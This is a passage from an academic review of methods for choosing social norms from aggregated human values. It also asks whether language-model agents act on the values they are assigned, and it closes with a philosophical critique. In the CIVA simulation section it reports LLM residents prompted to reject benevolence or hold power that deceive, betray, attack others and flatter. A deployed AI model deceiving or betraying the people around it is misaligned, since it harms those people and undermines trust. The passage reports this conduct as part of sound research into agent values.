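Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, offer guidelines for these choices, with participatory budgets, where residents vote on public projects, as their main example. The guidelines for p depend mainly on how much people disagree:

| Setting | Recommended p |
| --- | --- |
| High turnout, with voters who represent the city well | 1 |
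| Decisions that matter most to a minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps | Infinite |
| Turnout biased towards wealthier residents | Somewhere in between |

The first recommendation is sensible, but the other two wrongly equate having unusual values with being disadvantaged. A wheelchair user may rank values just as her neighbours do and still need a ramp far more than they do. Setting p to infinity would not help her, because it protects the person whose value system is furthest from the compromise, and that person could be wealthy. It would be better to record how much a ramp promotes the values of people who can't use stairs.

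An intermediate p is also a poor way to correct biased turnout. It gives more weight to outliers, whatever their income, and can't restore the views of people who never answered. If the data includes some low-income residents but too few, raising their weights wᵢ can correct the imbalance directly, as pollsters do when a sample contains too few young people.

Abia Alonso and colleagues are more convincing about when it makes sense to aggregate. People may disagree about what a value means as well as how much it matters. For example, Lera-Leri and colleagues note that respect at a funeral calls for black clothes in Western cultures and white ones in Asian cultures. Their method therefore finds separate compromises on how far each action promotes each value and how much the values matter.

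Finding a compromise between people's interpretations of a value works when they differ a little, but it can produce nonsense when they are opposed. Some people think that security requires gun control, and others think it requires being able to defend themselves with a gun. If half the population judges gun ownership at −1 for security and the other half at 1, the average is 0, which means that guns have no bearing on security, and neither half believes that. With p at 1, every figure from −1 to 1 is equally good, so the method doesn't select one.

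Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest replacing the disputed value, security, with two clearer ones, public security and personal security. People can then agree on what each value means, even if they openly disagree about which matters more. Schwartz and colleagues divided security in much the same way for psychological reasons. On a subject like traffic, almost everyone links security to the risk of an accident, so the decision maker can assume one shared meaning and aggregate only the rankings.

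A compromise value system may also lead to decisions that few people would make. With infinite p, the border authority checks passports even though two of the three people would open the border. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle called minimal decision divergence, which measures the distance between two value systems by how much the decisions they lead to differ. For a participatory budget, the best compromise would be the value system that funds projects most like the ones each resident's own values would fund. They have not yet developed a method based on this principle, and they expect one to need more data and computing power than a general method. The idea seems right for norm selection, since people have to live under the norms rather than the value system that produced them.

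### Keeping several value systems

If a population falls into distinct groups, a compromise between them may represent nobody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form several agreements instead, and let each person limit how far she will move. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Each agent states how well each option serves each value, how much each value matters, and how far an agreement may depart from its own position on both.
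2. Agents link up with others whose positions are close enough to satisfy the stricter of the two limits.
3. In each round, an agent moves towards the positions of the agents it is linked to, while its own original position pulls it back.
4. Agents drop a link if keeping it would take them past their limits, and they can form new ones.
5. Agents that stay linked converge on a shared value system.

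No central computer needs to collect everybody's values, which the researchers consider an advantage in sensitive fields such as medicine.

An agent's satisfaction with a shared rating x is −((x − xᵢ) / (1 − ωᵢ))², where xᵢ is its own rating and ωᵢ is the weight it gives to the value. Satisfaction is 0 when the shared rating matches the agent's own, and it falls faster as the two move apart if the agent cares more about the value. In the researchers' example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and rate how safe a private car is on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows two possible results for this rating. In the second, nobody will link up with someone whose rating is more than 2.5 points from their own.

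| Friend | Own rating | Weight of safety | Satisfaction, one agreement at 3.1 | Satisfaction, separate agreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 7 | 0.2 | −24.3 | 0 (alone at 7) |
| Second | 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −1.6 (group at 2.5) |
| Third | 3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 (group at 2.5) |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.4 | −11.7 | −6.2 (group at 2.5) |

Total satisfaction rises from −36.1 to −8.3, mostly because the first friend no longer has to compromise. The second and third friends are slightly worse off because the first friend had been offsetting the fourth friend's influence.

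Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on the same two sources of data as Lera-Leri and colleagues, and report substantially higher individual satisfaction than with existing methods. This is to be expected when people may split up. If everyone refused to compromise at all, each person would be in a group of one and perfectly satisfied, but no one would have agreed on anything with anyone else. So we can't use satisfaction to decide how many groups a society should have. The method also doesn't tell the four friends how to choose a way to travel if they want to go together.

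### Learning the groups from people's choices

The methods above start from already measured value systems. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn the value systems and the groups together. They ask each agent to compare pairs of behaviours, first by how well they serve a particular value and then overall.

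One test case is a simulated fire in a building. Firefighters weigh professionalism, meaning good practice, against proximity, meaning saving lives at all costs. Suppose plan A scores 7 for professionalism and 4 for proximity, and plan B scores 5 for both. A firefighter who prefers A must give professionalism more than a third of the total weight. After enough such comparisons, the program can closely estimate the firefighter's weights.

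People don't always choose consistently, so the program uses a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

where A and B stand for the weighted scores of the two plans. With equal weights, the plans score 5.5 and 5, so the model predicts that the firefighter will choose A about 62 per cent of the time.

The program then alternates between assigning each agent to the group whose weights best predict that agent's choices and adjusting each group's weights and the shared scores to fit the choices better. Meanwhile, it learns how to act on each group's values and queries the agents about the behaviours it is trying out. It searches for groups that represent their members well but differ from each other, because otherwise it could give every agent its own group.

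The researchers tested the method on 15 simulated firefighters with five different value systems, and on 28 simulated agents with 14 value systems in a driving task that involved achievement, safety and comfort. They ran each test ten times and compared the method with their earlier one, which makes no new queries during learning, and with PbMORL, an existing method that doesn't identify groups. The table shows how often a group's value system agreed with its members' own comparisons.

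| Method | Firefighters: agreement | Firefighters: groups found | Driving: agreement | Driving: groups found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New method | 96.8% | 4 or 5 | 90.8% | 4 to 6 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 2 to 4 | 89.0% | 5 to 9 |
| Earlier method | 91.5% | 2 | 77.1% | 1 to 5 |

The new method represented the agents best in both tests, though its lead over PbMORL in the driving task was small. It also learned the meaning of most values well, but for comfort it matched the agents' judgements only 75 per cent of the time. Some groups were barely distinct. On average, the two most similar groups in a run disagreed on only about 5 per cent of comparisons, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found cases where two groups had different value systems but behaved the same way.

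These results come from simulated agents who all understood each value in the same way and weighed values by the formula that the program was trying to learn. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think that people in many fields, such as medicine, nearly agree on what values mean. The European data show that such agreement can't be assumed, since religious Swedes and religious Albanians judge the same actions in opposite ways. The method would suit a single profession or country better than Europe as a whole.

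Neither method selects norms, but a decision maker could run a norm selection program once for each group and compare the results. The European data illustrate what this comparison might show if we treat each group's average judgement as its decision.

| Country | Adoption by same-sex couples | Divorce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | Both groups permit | Both groups permit |
| Czech Republic | Religious group prohibits, non-religious group permits | Both groups permit |
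| Albania | Both groups prohibit | Both groups prohibit |

The two groups disagree only about adoption in the Czech Republic, so only that question requires a compromise between them. A single national score doesn't show this disagreement. Comparing the two groups still hides disagreement within each one, and the religious Czechs' judgement in favour of divorce is only 0.01.

### Negotiating and deliberating

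People can also bargain over the norms themselves. Serramia and colleagues describe a framework, introduced by Reyhan Aydoğan and others in 2021, in which agents establish norms by negotiating based on their individual values. In that framework, values support or oppose statements about the situation and the action, while Serramia and colleagues score the norm as a whole.

Negotiation differs from aggregation mainly because each side can refuse. For example, suppose Ana and Ben share a building and are considering a camera at the entrance, which by their own values is worth 5 to Ana and −1 to Ben. Under aggregation, the camera would be installed because the scores add up to 4. In a negotiation, Ben would refuse unless Ana offered something in return. If she agreed to let residents play music until midnight, worth −1 to her and 4 to him, the package would be worth 4 to her and 3 to him, and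 both could accept it.

The right to refuse protects Ben, but also whoever benefits from the existing rules. If the camera were already there, Ana would have no reason to give it up without compensation, however much Ben disliked it. Bargaining is also hard to organise for a whole country. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues point out that negotiation scales poorly and often fails when there are many people or their differences are large.

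Deliberation is another possibility, since people sometimes change their minds when they hear each other's reasons. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a town without the money for detailed surveys could ask a panel of citizens to draft a shared value system. Even if the panel doesn't reach agreement, its members may settle what they mean by a word like "security", which makes their rankings easier to combine. The result may depend on who is on the panel, and groups are prone to conformity and polarisation. The Delphi method reduces some of these pressures by having experts answer questionnaires anonymously and revise their answers between rounds.

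### Weighing votes against values

Participatory budgets combine these problems because the people who vote are rarely typical of the people affected. Abia Alonso and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 such budgets worldwide in 2021. The one in Paris is among the most successful, but its 137,622 voters in 2023 were only about 6.5 per cent of residents. Studies have found that low turnout tends to benefit wealthier citizens.

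In one response to this, Serramia and others looked for a way to spend the budget that considers both the votes and the values of the whole society. According to Abia Alonso and colleagues, tests on real data showed that the compromise satisfied both voters and non-voters. That is encouraging, but it matters how non-voters' satisfaction is measured. If it is calculated from society's values, it will tend to rise whenever the method considers those values. Asking non-voters what they think of the chosen projects would be a better test.

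Someone also has to decide how much votes should count compared with values. For example, a city may be able to afford only one of two projects, a sports hall and a park, that cost the same. The hall gets 60 per cent of the votes and the park 40 per cent, but the park scores 0.9 on the city's values and the hall only 0.2. If the city takes a weighted average of vote share and value score, the hall wins only if votes have more than 78 per cent of the weight.

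Giving values more weight helps residents who didn't vote, but it also lets officials overrule a clear choice by those who did. The voters compared actual projects, while the value scores depend on a survey and on someone's judgement that parks serve the values people reported. People who don't vote may not answer surveys either, so a city that wants to represent them should first check that its survey reached them.

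## Do language-model agents choose norms by the values they are given?

The builder of a language-model agent can specify its values, whereas a city has to measure those of its residents. Such an agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to predict text, to read a description of the agent's situation and choose what to do. If an assigned ranking of values reliably determined which rules an agent supported and obeyed, a designer could test norms on agents before enacting them for people.

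### How designers give an agent values

The simplest way to give a model a value is to add a passage such as "you value security" to its prompt. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it favours the value without an instruction in the prompt. Steering shifts the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes text, in a direction associated with the value, without changing the prompt or the weights.

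The three methods may differ in reliability. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) say that changing a model's weights controls its behaviour much more robustly than prompting it. But prompting takes fewer resources and is easier to reverse, and most of the experiments described here use it.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested how well a prompt works. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics, and had two language models write possible actions for each of Schwartz's ten values. This produced ValAct-15k, which has 15,000 questions, with four actions per question, each expressing a different value.

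In one condition, the researchers named a value and told the model to pick the action that best reflected it. Four models picked correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on average, slightly below the 91.3 per cent that two human experts achieved on a sample of 50 questions. In the other condition, the model had to answer as a person who strongly held the value. Accuracy fell slightly. The drop was largest for Gemini-2.5-Pro, at 3.9 per cent on average and 6.6 per cent for achievement. Huang and colleagues see this as resistance to role play, but part of the drop may be a more realistic portrayal of someone with several values, since a person who prizes achievement will sometimes put her family first.

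### Stating a value and acting on it

A model that can play a benevolent person when asked might not favour benevolence otherwise. Huang and colleagues therefore had ten models complete a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then choose actions in the scenarios with no value named. They gave the same two tasks to 55 people born and living in the United States, and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks. Each value's score in the scenarios was the percentage of choices that expressed it, minus the 10 per cent expected by chance.

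The correlation between stated values and choices was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. These figures compare average profiles across the ten values, whereas studies of people usually test whether individuals who rank a value higher act on it more. With only ten values, the difference is far too small to show that people are more consistent than models.

The options offered may explain part of the gap. The models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or above, and with the human average at 0.99. If the careful option is the best advice for someone in debt, people and models will choose it whatever they say about security. Individual people differed far more than the models did, although some of that difference was noise, since people gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time when a scenario came up twice.

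Models' stated values also depend more on wording than their choices do. When Huang and colleagues rephrased their prompts in five ways, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 per cent on average and scenario choices by 2.5 per cent. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which also compares the values that models state with the actions they select, guards against the effects of wording by varying the context, options and instructions in each prompt. To learn what a model will do, designers should observe its choices rather than rely on a questionnaire.

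### A community of agents with controlled values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied whether assigned values change the behaviour of a whole community. Their main simulation, CIVA, starts with 25 residents, all run by the model GPT-4o, and three factories. Each day has four steps:

1. A resident reviews its resources, its surroundings and its memories of the last three days.
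2. It exchanges messages with the residents it can see.
3. It chooses whether to work, explore, pay to create a new resident or do nothing. It may also give resources away, attack another resident or propose merging two factories.
4. Each factory divides its output equally among its workers, and every resident consumes about one unit. Residents who can't pay this cost die.

Residents begin with 7 to 9 units, enough for about a week. The factories have a combined capacity of 25 units a day, and a factory with n workers produces 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))) of its capacity. If three equal factories shared 25 workers evenly, they would produce about 17 units a day, but the residents need 25. Merging all three would raise output to almost 25. Residents therefore have a strong reason to organise, but also a reason to want fewer people to feed.

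An attack on an equally rich resident succeeds half the time, and a richer attacker has better odds. If the attack succeeds, the victim dies and the attacker takes their resources. An attacker who fails loses nothing, and no rule forbids attacking.

Zhang and colleagues varied Schwartz's ten values one at a time, using a short passage to tell residents to hold or reject each one. Residents told to reject benevolence, for example, read that they "act with indifference toward others' needs". This comes close to telling the agents how to behave, which goes beyond ranking benevolence lower.

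The researchers used two questionnaires to check their control over the values, and found that each prompt clearly changed the value it named. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.48 for benevolence without a prompt, 5.93 when told to hold it and 1.21 when told to reject it. For power, the scores were 3.19, 5.97 and 1.11.

The prompts worked less well on the values related to the named one. Schwartz's circle predicts which of these should rise and which should fall, but only 47 to 51 per cent moved as predicted. That is about what one would expect if each were equally likely to move either way, though Zhang and colleagues call it high. The prompts therefore don't seem to give an agent the connected set of priorities that Schwartz found in people. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of how an agent will make decisions, so its behaviour in the simulation is better evidence that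 the prompts worked.

| Change to every resident's values | Effect on the population | Effect on behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold benevolence | More stable | More cooperation, but also more flattery |
| Reject benevolence | Collapses quickly | More deceptive messages |
| Reject security | Collapses quickly | |
| Hold power | Stays low | More betrayal and deception |
| Hold stimulation | Stays low | |
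| Hold tradition | Somewhat lower | More cooperation and more equal wealth |
| Reject tradition | Brief boom, then settles | |
| Hold or reject conformity | Hardly changes | |

Benevolence and power had roughly the expected effects. Cooperation fell from about 90 to 70 per cent of all acts of cooperation and betrayal as residents came to value power, although output per resident rose. More surprisingly, tradition made nearly all such acts cooperative and lowered the Gini index of inequality from about 0.5 to 0.3, but also held the population down.

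A value can affect a community even when only some of its members hold it. Zhang and colleagues estimated the margin between a community's usual stable population and the size below which it tends to collapse. This margin shrank from 19.0 residents to 5.4 when half the residents rejected benevolence, and to 11.2 when half rejected power. The exact tipping points are uncertain. The main text puts the one for rejecting benevolence at about a quarter of residents, while the appendix describes sharp changes for benevolence at about half, and each level of rejection was tested in only three runs with 15 residents.

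The results for benevolence held with 100 residents, and a Mistral model showed similar patterns. GPT-5 labelled the behaviour, and the researchers found no mistakes in 30 extracts they checked by hand. These results are good evidence that value prompts change what agents do in a harsh, lawless setting. Zhang and colleagues accept that scarcity makes benevolence unusually important there and that a richer or better regulated society might behave differently.

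### Values in the tasks that agents carry out

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the values that agents show when nobody assigns them any, whereas CIVA's residents are told which value to hold. It includes 394 simulated environments, each a small program with its own data and tools, and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. The instructions don't mention the conflict, so it emerges only as the agent works. The tasks cover 28 value systems, including Schwartz's, and psychologists reviewed every task and repaired or rewrote the faulty ones.

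Each task comes with two example solutions, one for each value, and a list of behaviors to look for in the agent. A language model reads the record of the agent's actions and scores each item 0, 1 or 2. The agent's adherence to a value is its weighted score divided by the maximum possible. If three items for security have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent scores 2, 1 and 0 on them, its adherence is 5/8, or 6.25 on a ten-point scale. The researchers also recorded which of the two values scored higher in each task and ranked the values from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model.

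Dong and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Schwartz tasks, average adherence was highest for security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49), and lowest for benevolence (5.23), stimulation (5.00) and hedonism (4.96). But in the questionnaires that Huang and colleagues used, models put benevolence among their top values and gave security little priority. The two studies used different models and situations, but when Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as both multiple-choice questions and tasks, the value profiles still differed sharply. One possible reason is that most jobs require careful handling of data, which counts as security, while few involve people close to the agent whom it could care for.

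Dong and colleagues emphasise how similar the models are, and average scores were within 1.25 points of each other on each of the four value systems they highlight. The models differed more on some single values. Scores for adherence to scientific understanding, one of a set of everyday life values, ranged from 3.7 to 8.2.

An agent's values also depend on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. The researchers moved three models from ReAct, a basic loop of reasoning and acting, to the harnesses Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second in Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of Schwartz's values. The same harness could push two models in opposite directions, so testing it on one model does not predict its effect on another. A designer who relied on an agent's respect for rules would have to test it again after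 changing the harness.

The last experiment comes closest to giving an agent a complete value system. For each of three models, Dong and colleagues chose a target ranking of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and tried to make the model's behavior match it.

| Method | Concerns in exactly the right place, out of five |
| --- | --- |
| A prompt, in ReAct | 1.3 |
| A skill, in the best of three harnesses for each model | 3.7 |

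A skill is a set of instructions embedded in the harness. With a skill in Codex, GPT-5.4 matched the whole target ranking. The prompt did little better than a random order, which puts one of the five items in the right place on average. But the researchers changed the harness along with the method and counted only the best harness for each model, so the figures overstate what skills alone contribute.

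### From actions to norms

In ValAct-15k and Agent-ValueBench, the agent decides what to do in one situation, and in CIVA it decides what to do each day. None of these experiments gives the agent a set of norms to choose from, so any conclusion about which norms it would choose must be inferred from its behaviour.

That inference can easily go wrong. Residents who value power attack more often, but they would not necessarily oppose a ban on attacks. A poor resident who values power could vote for the ban because it expects to be the next victim, then break it once it is rich. A ban was an obvious norm for the residents of CIVA to propose, but the study did not measure whether they agreed on one. It could have tested norm choice directly by keeping the same value prompts and letting the residents propose rules, vote on them and decide whether to obey.

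Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. They found that many leave concepts such as values and norms undefined, or confuse them with the desired behaviour. A good score for "values" may therefore be no evidence of how a model treats rules.

### Norms as patterns of approval and disapproval

An agent may also adopt norms without weighing values. Leibo and colleagues argue that people do this, and model them as actors with something like a language model in their heads. In this model, a person works out what kind of situation she is in and what kind of person she is, and then does what such a person would do there. She does this by completing a pattern, without first having to rank values or measure utility.

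In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory contains the fact that she likes apples, so she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but in many more situations. Leibo and colleagues build their account of norms from three definitions:

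- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. If they remembered different precedents, they would behave differently.
- A sanction is anything people do to express approval or disapproval. It need not reward or punish its target. A friend who complains about the prime minister's conduct doesn't affect the prime minister, but teaches the listener what people expect of someone in that office.
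- A behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning, shared widely among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

They conjecture that newcomers to a society adopt its norms by observing who gets praised or criticised for what. The norms persist because each act of criticism sets a precedent for the next. At first, a person has to recall a new rule from explicit memory. After enough repetition, the rule becomes part of the network itself, and she follows it without thinking.

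Leibo and colleagues support the theory with existing research on people. Expert Hadza bow makers did not understand some of the trade-offs in their own designs, and many justified their choices by saying this was the Hadza way or the elders had taught them. In an experiment by Centola and colleagues, a whole group switched to a new convention once the minority that held it passed about 25 per cent. These cases show that people can take up a practice without weighing values, but not that they would ignore their values when a norm clearly conflicted with them.

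The main argument for the theory is its simplicity. It relies on one mechanism, pattern completion, whereas theories of rational choice need both a drive to maximise utility and a utility function that the modeller supplies. But pattern completion requires a network that has already absorbed a whole culture, which is a large assumption. The theory also explains less about how a legislature chooses a new rule, because there is no pattern of sanctioning to observe before the rule exists.

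Pattern completion can also explain the behaviour of agents with assigned values. A passage about loving power may simply prompt the model to act like the ambitious characters in its training text. The changes in CIVA therefore don't show that the residents weighed their values against anything.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

Experiments can test whether a language-model agent's choice of norm depends on its assigned values and the effects of each rule, or on the sanctions it remembers. No experiment can rule out that the agent is completing patterns, because a language model always produces its answers by continuing text.

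Suppose an agent joins a village with one well. The villagers must choose between two rules, drawing water only in the morning or only in the evening. The agent reads that one rule keeps the well from running dry but limits how much each person takes, while the other lets people take as much as they like but risks a shortage. The researchers swap which rule has which effect. In every case, the agent remembers villagers criticising people who drew water in the evening. It votes by secret ballot, and nobody will punish it for its choice.

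| Value the agent ranks first | Rule that protects the well | Vote if values decide | Vote if remembered sanctions decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Morning | Morning | Morning |
| Security | Evening | Evening | Morning |
| Freedom | Morning | Evening | Morning |
| Freedom | Evening | Morning | Morning |

The accounts predict different votes in the second and third rows. If agents vote for the evening there, they are following their values despite the sanctions they remember, but if they vote for the morning in all four rows, they are following the sanctions. The time of day has no obvious link with security or freedom, so an agent can't get the answer from a stereotype about people who hold those values.

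The researchers should also vary the memories. Leibo and colleagues define an agent as sensitive to convention if it would become more likely to switch behaviour as a larger fraction of its remembered precedents was replaced with the opposite behaviour. Researchers can actually make this edit with language-model agents. If votes followed the share of memories that favoured each rule, and swapping the rules' effects didn't change the votes, that would be strong evidence that the agents adopt norms through sanctioning.

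The results would be easier to interpret if some agents voted without an assigned value, because GPT-4o rates security at 4.98 out of 6 without any prompt and may favour the protective rule anyway. The researchers should also leave out agents who rank conformity first, since both accounts predict that these agents will follow their neighbours.

If agents chose norms by the values they were given, that would not refute the whole theory. Leibo and colleagues regard reasoning from consequences as a practice people learn from their culture, so they could say that the agents had completed the pattern of a careful planner. But they would have to give up the conjecture that newcomers adopt norms by observing sanctions, at least for these agents.

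Agents may well respond to both influences. If so, researchers could estimate the weight of each, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did for players of the ultimatum game. Researchers should record how agents vote separately from how they later act, because an agent might vote for the rule that protects the well and then draw water whenever its neighbours do.

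## Does a society's ranking of values justify the norms it selects?

An agent that always voted for the norm that best served its assigned values could still vote for a bad norm, because the method doesn't check whether the values or their order are any good. The same is true of a legislature. When Serramia and colleagues' program recommended that Albania prohibit divorce and adoption by same-sex couples, it did the arithmetic correctly, so anyone who objects to those laws has to object to the reasoning behind the method. That reasoning has three steps:

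1. Norms exist to serve values.
2. A society should live by its own values.
3. So the best norms for a society are those that serve its values most.

Serramia and colleagues state the second step openly in *Value-aligned AI*: "a society should be regulated according to its moral values". They mention that Kantian, Rawlsian and Lockean theories have long discussed how a society should establish norms, but don't defend their assumption against those theories. The third step assumes that one can compare values well enough to say which norms serve them most.

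### Duties that hold whatever values they serve

The first step is plausible for many norms. Nobody would defend a duty to keep left if it did nothing for safety or convenience. But moral theories disagree about whether all norms are justified this way. Consequentialists start from what is good and hold that the right choice is the one that brings about more of it. *Consequentialism* (2020) points out that such a theory doesn't seem to rule out any action in principle. Deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their results.

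The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting his organs. If nothing else is at stake, consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. Deontologists hold that the surgeon must obey the ban on killing rather than maximise compliance with it, so the surgeon may not kill one innocent person even to stop other people from killing five.

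Among consequentialists, rule-consequentialists most resemble someone selecting norms for a society. They judge an act by whether it fits the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. They can reject a rule that lets surgeons kill a healthy patient for his organs, since people would be afraid to go to hospital. But the patient's protection then depends on a prediction about how other people would react, which seems the wrong reason not to kill him.

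Serramia and colleagues say that their scoring method isn't strictly consequentialist, because it derives a norm's score from its support for values without weighing the consequences of actions. In 2023, however, they conceded that the approach is "inherently utilitarian". They warned that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and that promoting values may not be all that matters when deciding which norms to enact. They also conceded that where norms emerge without a designer, the method can only measure how well those norms fit the society's values.

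The denial and the concession are compatible. The method can treat killing as bad in itself, but it adds this judgement to all the others, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

Suppose a government considers permitting the police to torture suspects, and the decision maker judges that this fully promotes safety and fully demotes dignity. The method usually gives the higher-ranked value a weight of 2 and the lower a weight of 1. If a permission counts as much as an obligation, the norm scores 1 − 2 = −1 when dignity ranks first and 2 − 1 = 1 when safety does. The qualitative method also rejects torture in the first case and permits it in the second. Suspects are therefore safe from torture only while the public ranks dignity above safety, and the public may stop doing so after a terrorist attack, when suspects will most need protection.

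Even if the right were added to the list of values to solve this problem, a government that wanted as few violations as possible would have a reason to torture one person if this stopped others from torturing two. Robert Nozick used the phrase "utilitarianism of rights" for the view that respect for rights is one of the goods to maximise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a way around this, which is to let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. Abe can rank keeping his own promise above two other people keeping theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own. A government could likewise rank its own acts of torture as worse than any number of such acts by criminals. This gives the right answer as long as avoiding torture by the government stays at the top of the ranking. The public may rank that value lower in a later survey if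 they were the ones who put it there, but if the decision maker put it there instead, the ranking is no longer the society's own.

### Rights as fixed constraints

A simpler approach is to remove rights from the scoring and write them as constraints, like those the integer program already uses to avoid selecting conflicting norms together. As before, xᵢ is 1 if the program selects norm i and 0 if it doesn't.

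| Right | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody may be tortured | xᵢ = 0 for every norm that permits torture |
| Everyone accused of a crime gets a trial, before a jury or before judges | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, where the two norms set up the two kinds of trial |
| The state may not expose people's religion | x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1, where norm 3 creates a register of religion and norm 4 makes all registers public |

The program then looks for the highest score among the sets that remain. In the torture example with safety first, the constraint lowers the best score from 1 to 0. That difference is how much the society gives up, by its own ranking, to protect the right, and a decision maker could publish it. If the rights require two norms that conflict, the program has no solution. The decision maker then knows that the rights clash, but not which one should give way.

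With these constraints, the first step no longer holds for all norms. Values are used only to choose among norms that respect the rights, and the rights need a justification that doesn't come from the ranking. Serramia and colleagues come close to accepting this when they require each candidate norm to be acceptable on its own, since the policy maker then needs a standard other than the ranking for rejecting candidates. But checking candidates one at a time would miss the last case in the table, where each norm may be harmless without the other.

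A right need not be absolute. *On Defending Deontology* (1998) argues that anyone who thinks nobody should kill, torture or lie just to make the world slightly better already rejects direct consequentialism. They can still allow exceptions in a dire emergency. The program could represent such a right as a penalty T, subtracted from the score of any norm that violates it, so that only a norm with benefits greater than T could pass. This is mathematically the same as adding a value with weight T that the norm fully demotes. A right with a threshold therefore works like a very heavy value, except that the public's ranking doesn't set its weight.

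### From what people value to what is right

The second step moves from a fact about a society to a conclusion about how to govern it. Suppose a Schwartz questionnaire shows that most people in a country rank security above self-direction. This is a finding about what motivates them. Concluding that a night-time curfew is right requires a further premise, such as "a norm is right if it serves the value that most people rank first", which no questionnaire could establish. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought".

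The premise also gives the wrong answer in clear cases. In a slave-holding society, an accurate survey might find that people rank tradition and power well above universalism, even if it included the slaves. The program could then select norms that protect slavery, and better data would make this more likely.

A defender of the method can appeal to democratic legitimacy and argue that a society is entitled to decide for itself, even if it decides wrongly. A citizen can think a law is wrong and still accept that parliament was entitled to pass it. This is a good reason to give the public's values some authority, but a survey lacks much of what gives a vote its authority. People who told the European Values Study that religion was important to them weren't voting on a divorce law. They heard no debate about one, and they can't remove the person who turned their answers into weights.

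The defender could meet most of this objection by having the program draft proposals for an elected parliament to debate. But a majority that took the vote away from a minority would destroy the fairness that its own claim to decide rests on, so the appeal to democracy needs a few fixed constraints too.

A moral relativist holds that what is right in a society is whatever its values support, so there is no further standard by which the Albanian prohibitions could be wrong. This view makes moral reform hard to understand. An abolitionist in the slave-holding society would be wrong until she convinced the majority, and then she would be right, although nothing about slavery had changed.

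The relativist can reply that the abolitionist appeals to values her society already holds, such as fairness, and shows that slavery violates them. Reformers often argue this way. But if they can be right before the majority agrees, a survey's ranking is only a provisional account of the society's values. The relativist also has to say which group counts as the society. Religious and non-religious Czechs judge adoption by same-sex couples differently but live under the same law, and relativism alone gives no reason to prefer the larger group's values.

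A weaker version of the second step holds despite these objections. People have a reason to want norms they can endorse, so a society's ranking of values counts in favour of the norms that fit it, though other considerations can outweigh this support.

### What makes an order of values acceptable?

Bench-Capon and Modgil, who face the same problem with single agents, suggest looking for an acceptable order of values in two places.

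The first is the law, where a judge who decides a hard case often puts one value above another. A program can therefore search for the ranking of values that best explains a series of decisions. One such program, AGATHA, builds a theory of the cases and revises it until it finds the best explanation available. Bench-Capon and Modgil assume that the moral ranking is at least compatible with the legal one. They add that the legal ranking can change, and quote Justice Marshall's remark in *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case, that precedent "would bow to changing values".

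They also look to stories. People wrote fables and parables to recommend an order of values, so the choices in them are stark and the right answer is usually obvious.

Bench-Capon and Modgil don't propose machine learning for this task. A program that finds norms in a large set of cases relies on how many cases support each norm, but a single decision by the right court can create an exception or settle a conflict.

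Court decisions and fables are better evidence than a survey of motives, because they are about what someone ought to do. But courts have enforced slavery too, so the ranking of values behind their decisions can also be bad. Bench-Capon and Modgil use "acceptable" in two senses. They want agents to make choices that their society will accept. They also say it would be morally unacceptable for the ant in their fable to withhold the food he promised when he has plenty, which sounds like a judgement on his ranking, whatever other ants think of it. If a society approved of breaking such promises, doing so would be acceptable in the first sense but not the second, and the methods they describe could find only the ranking that the society accepts.

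Several rankings of values may explain the same decisions equally well. Bench-Capon and Modgil see some benefit in this, since giving every agent the same ranking would impose the designer's morality, and different rankings might suit different social roles. Agents can keep different rankings when choosing their own conduct, but a legislature that has to pass one law for everyone must resolve the disagreement.

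### Do values share one scale?

Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that, if he is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Norm selection programs maximise utility functions of this kind.

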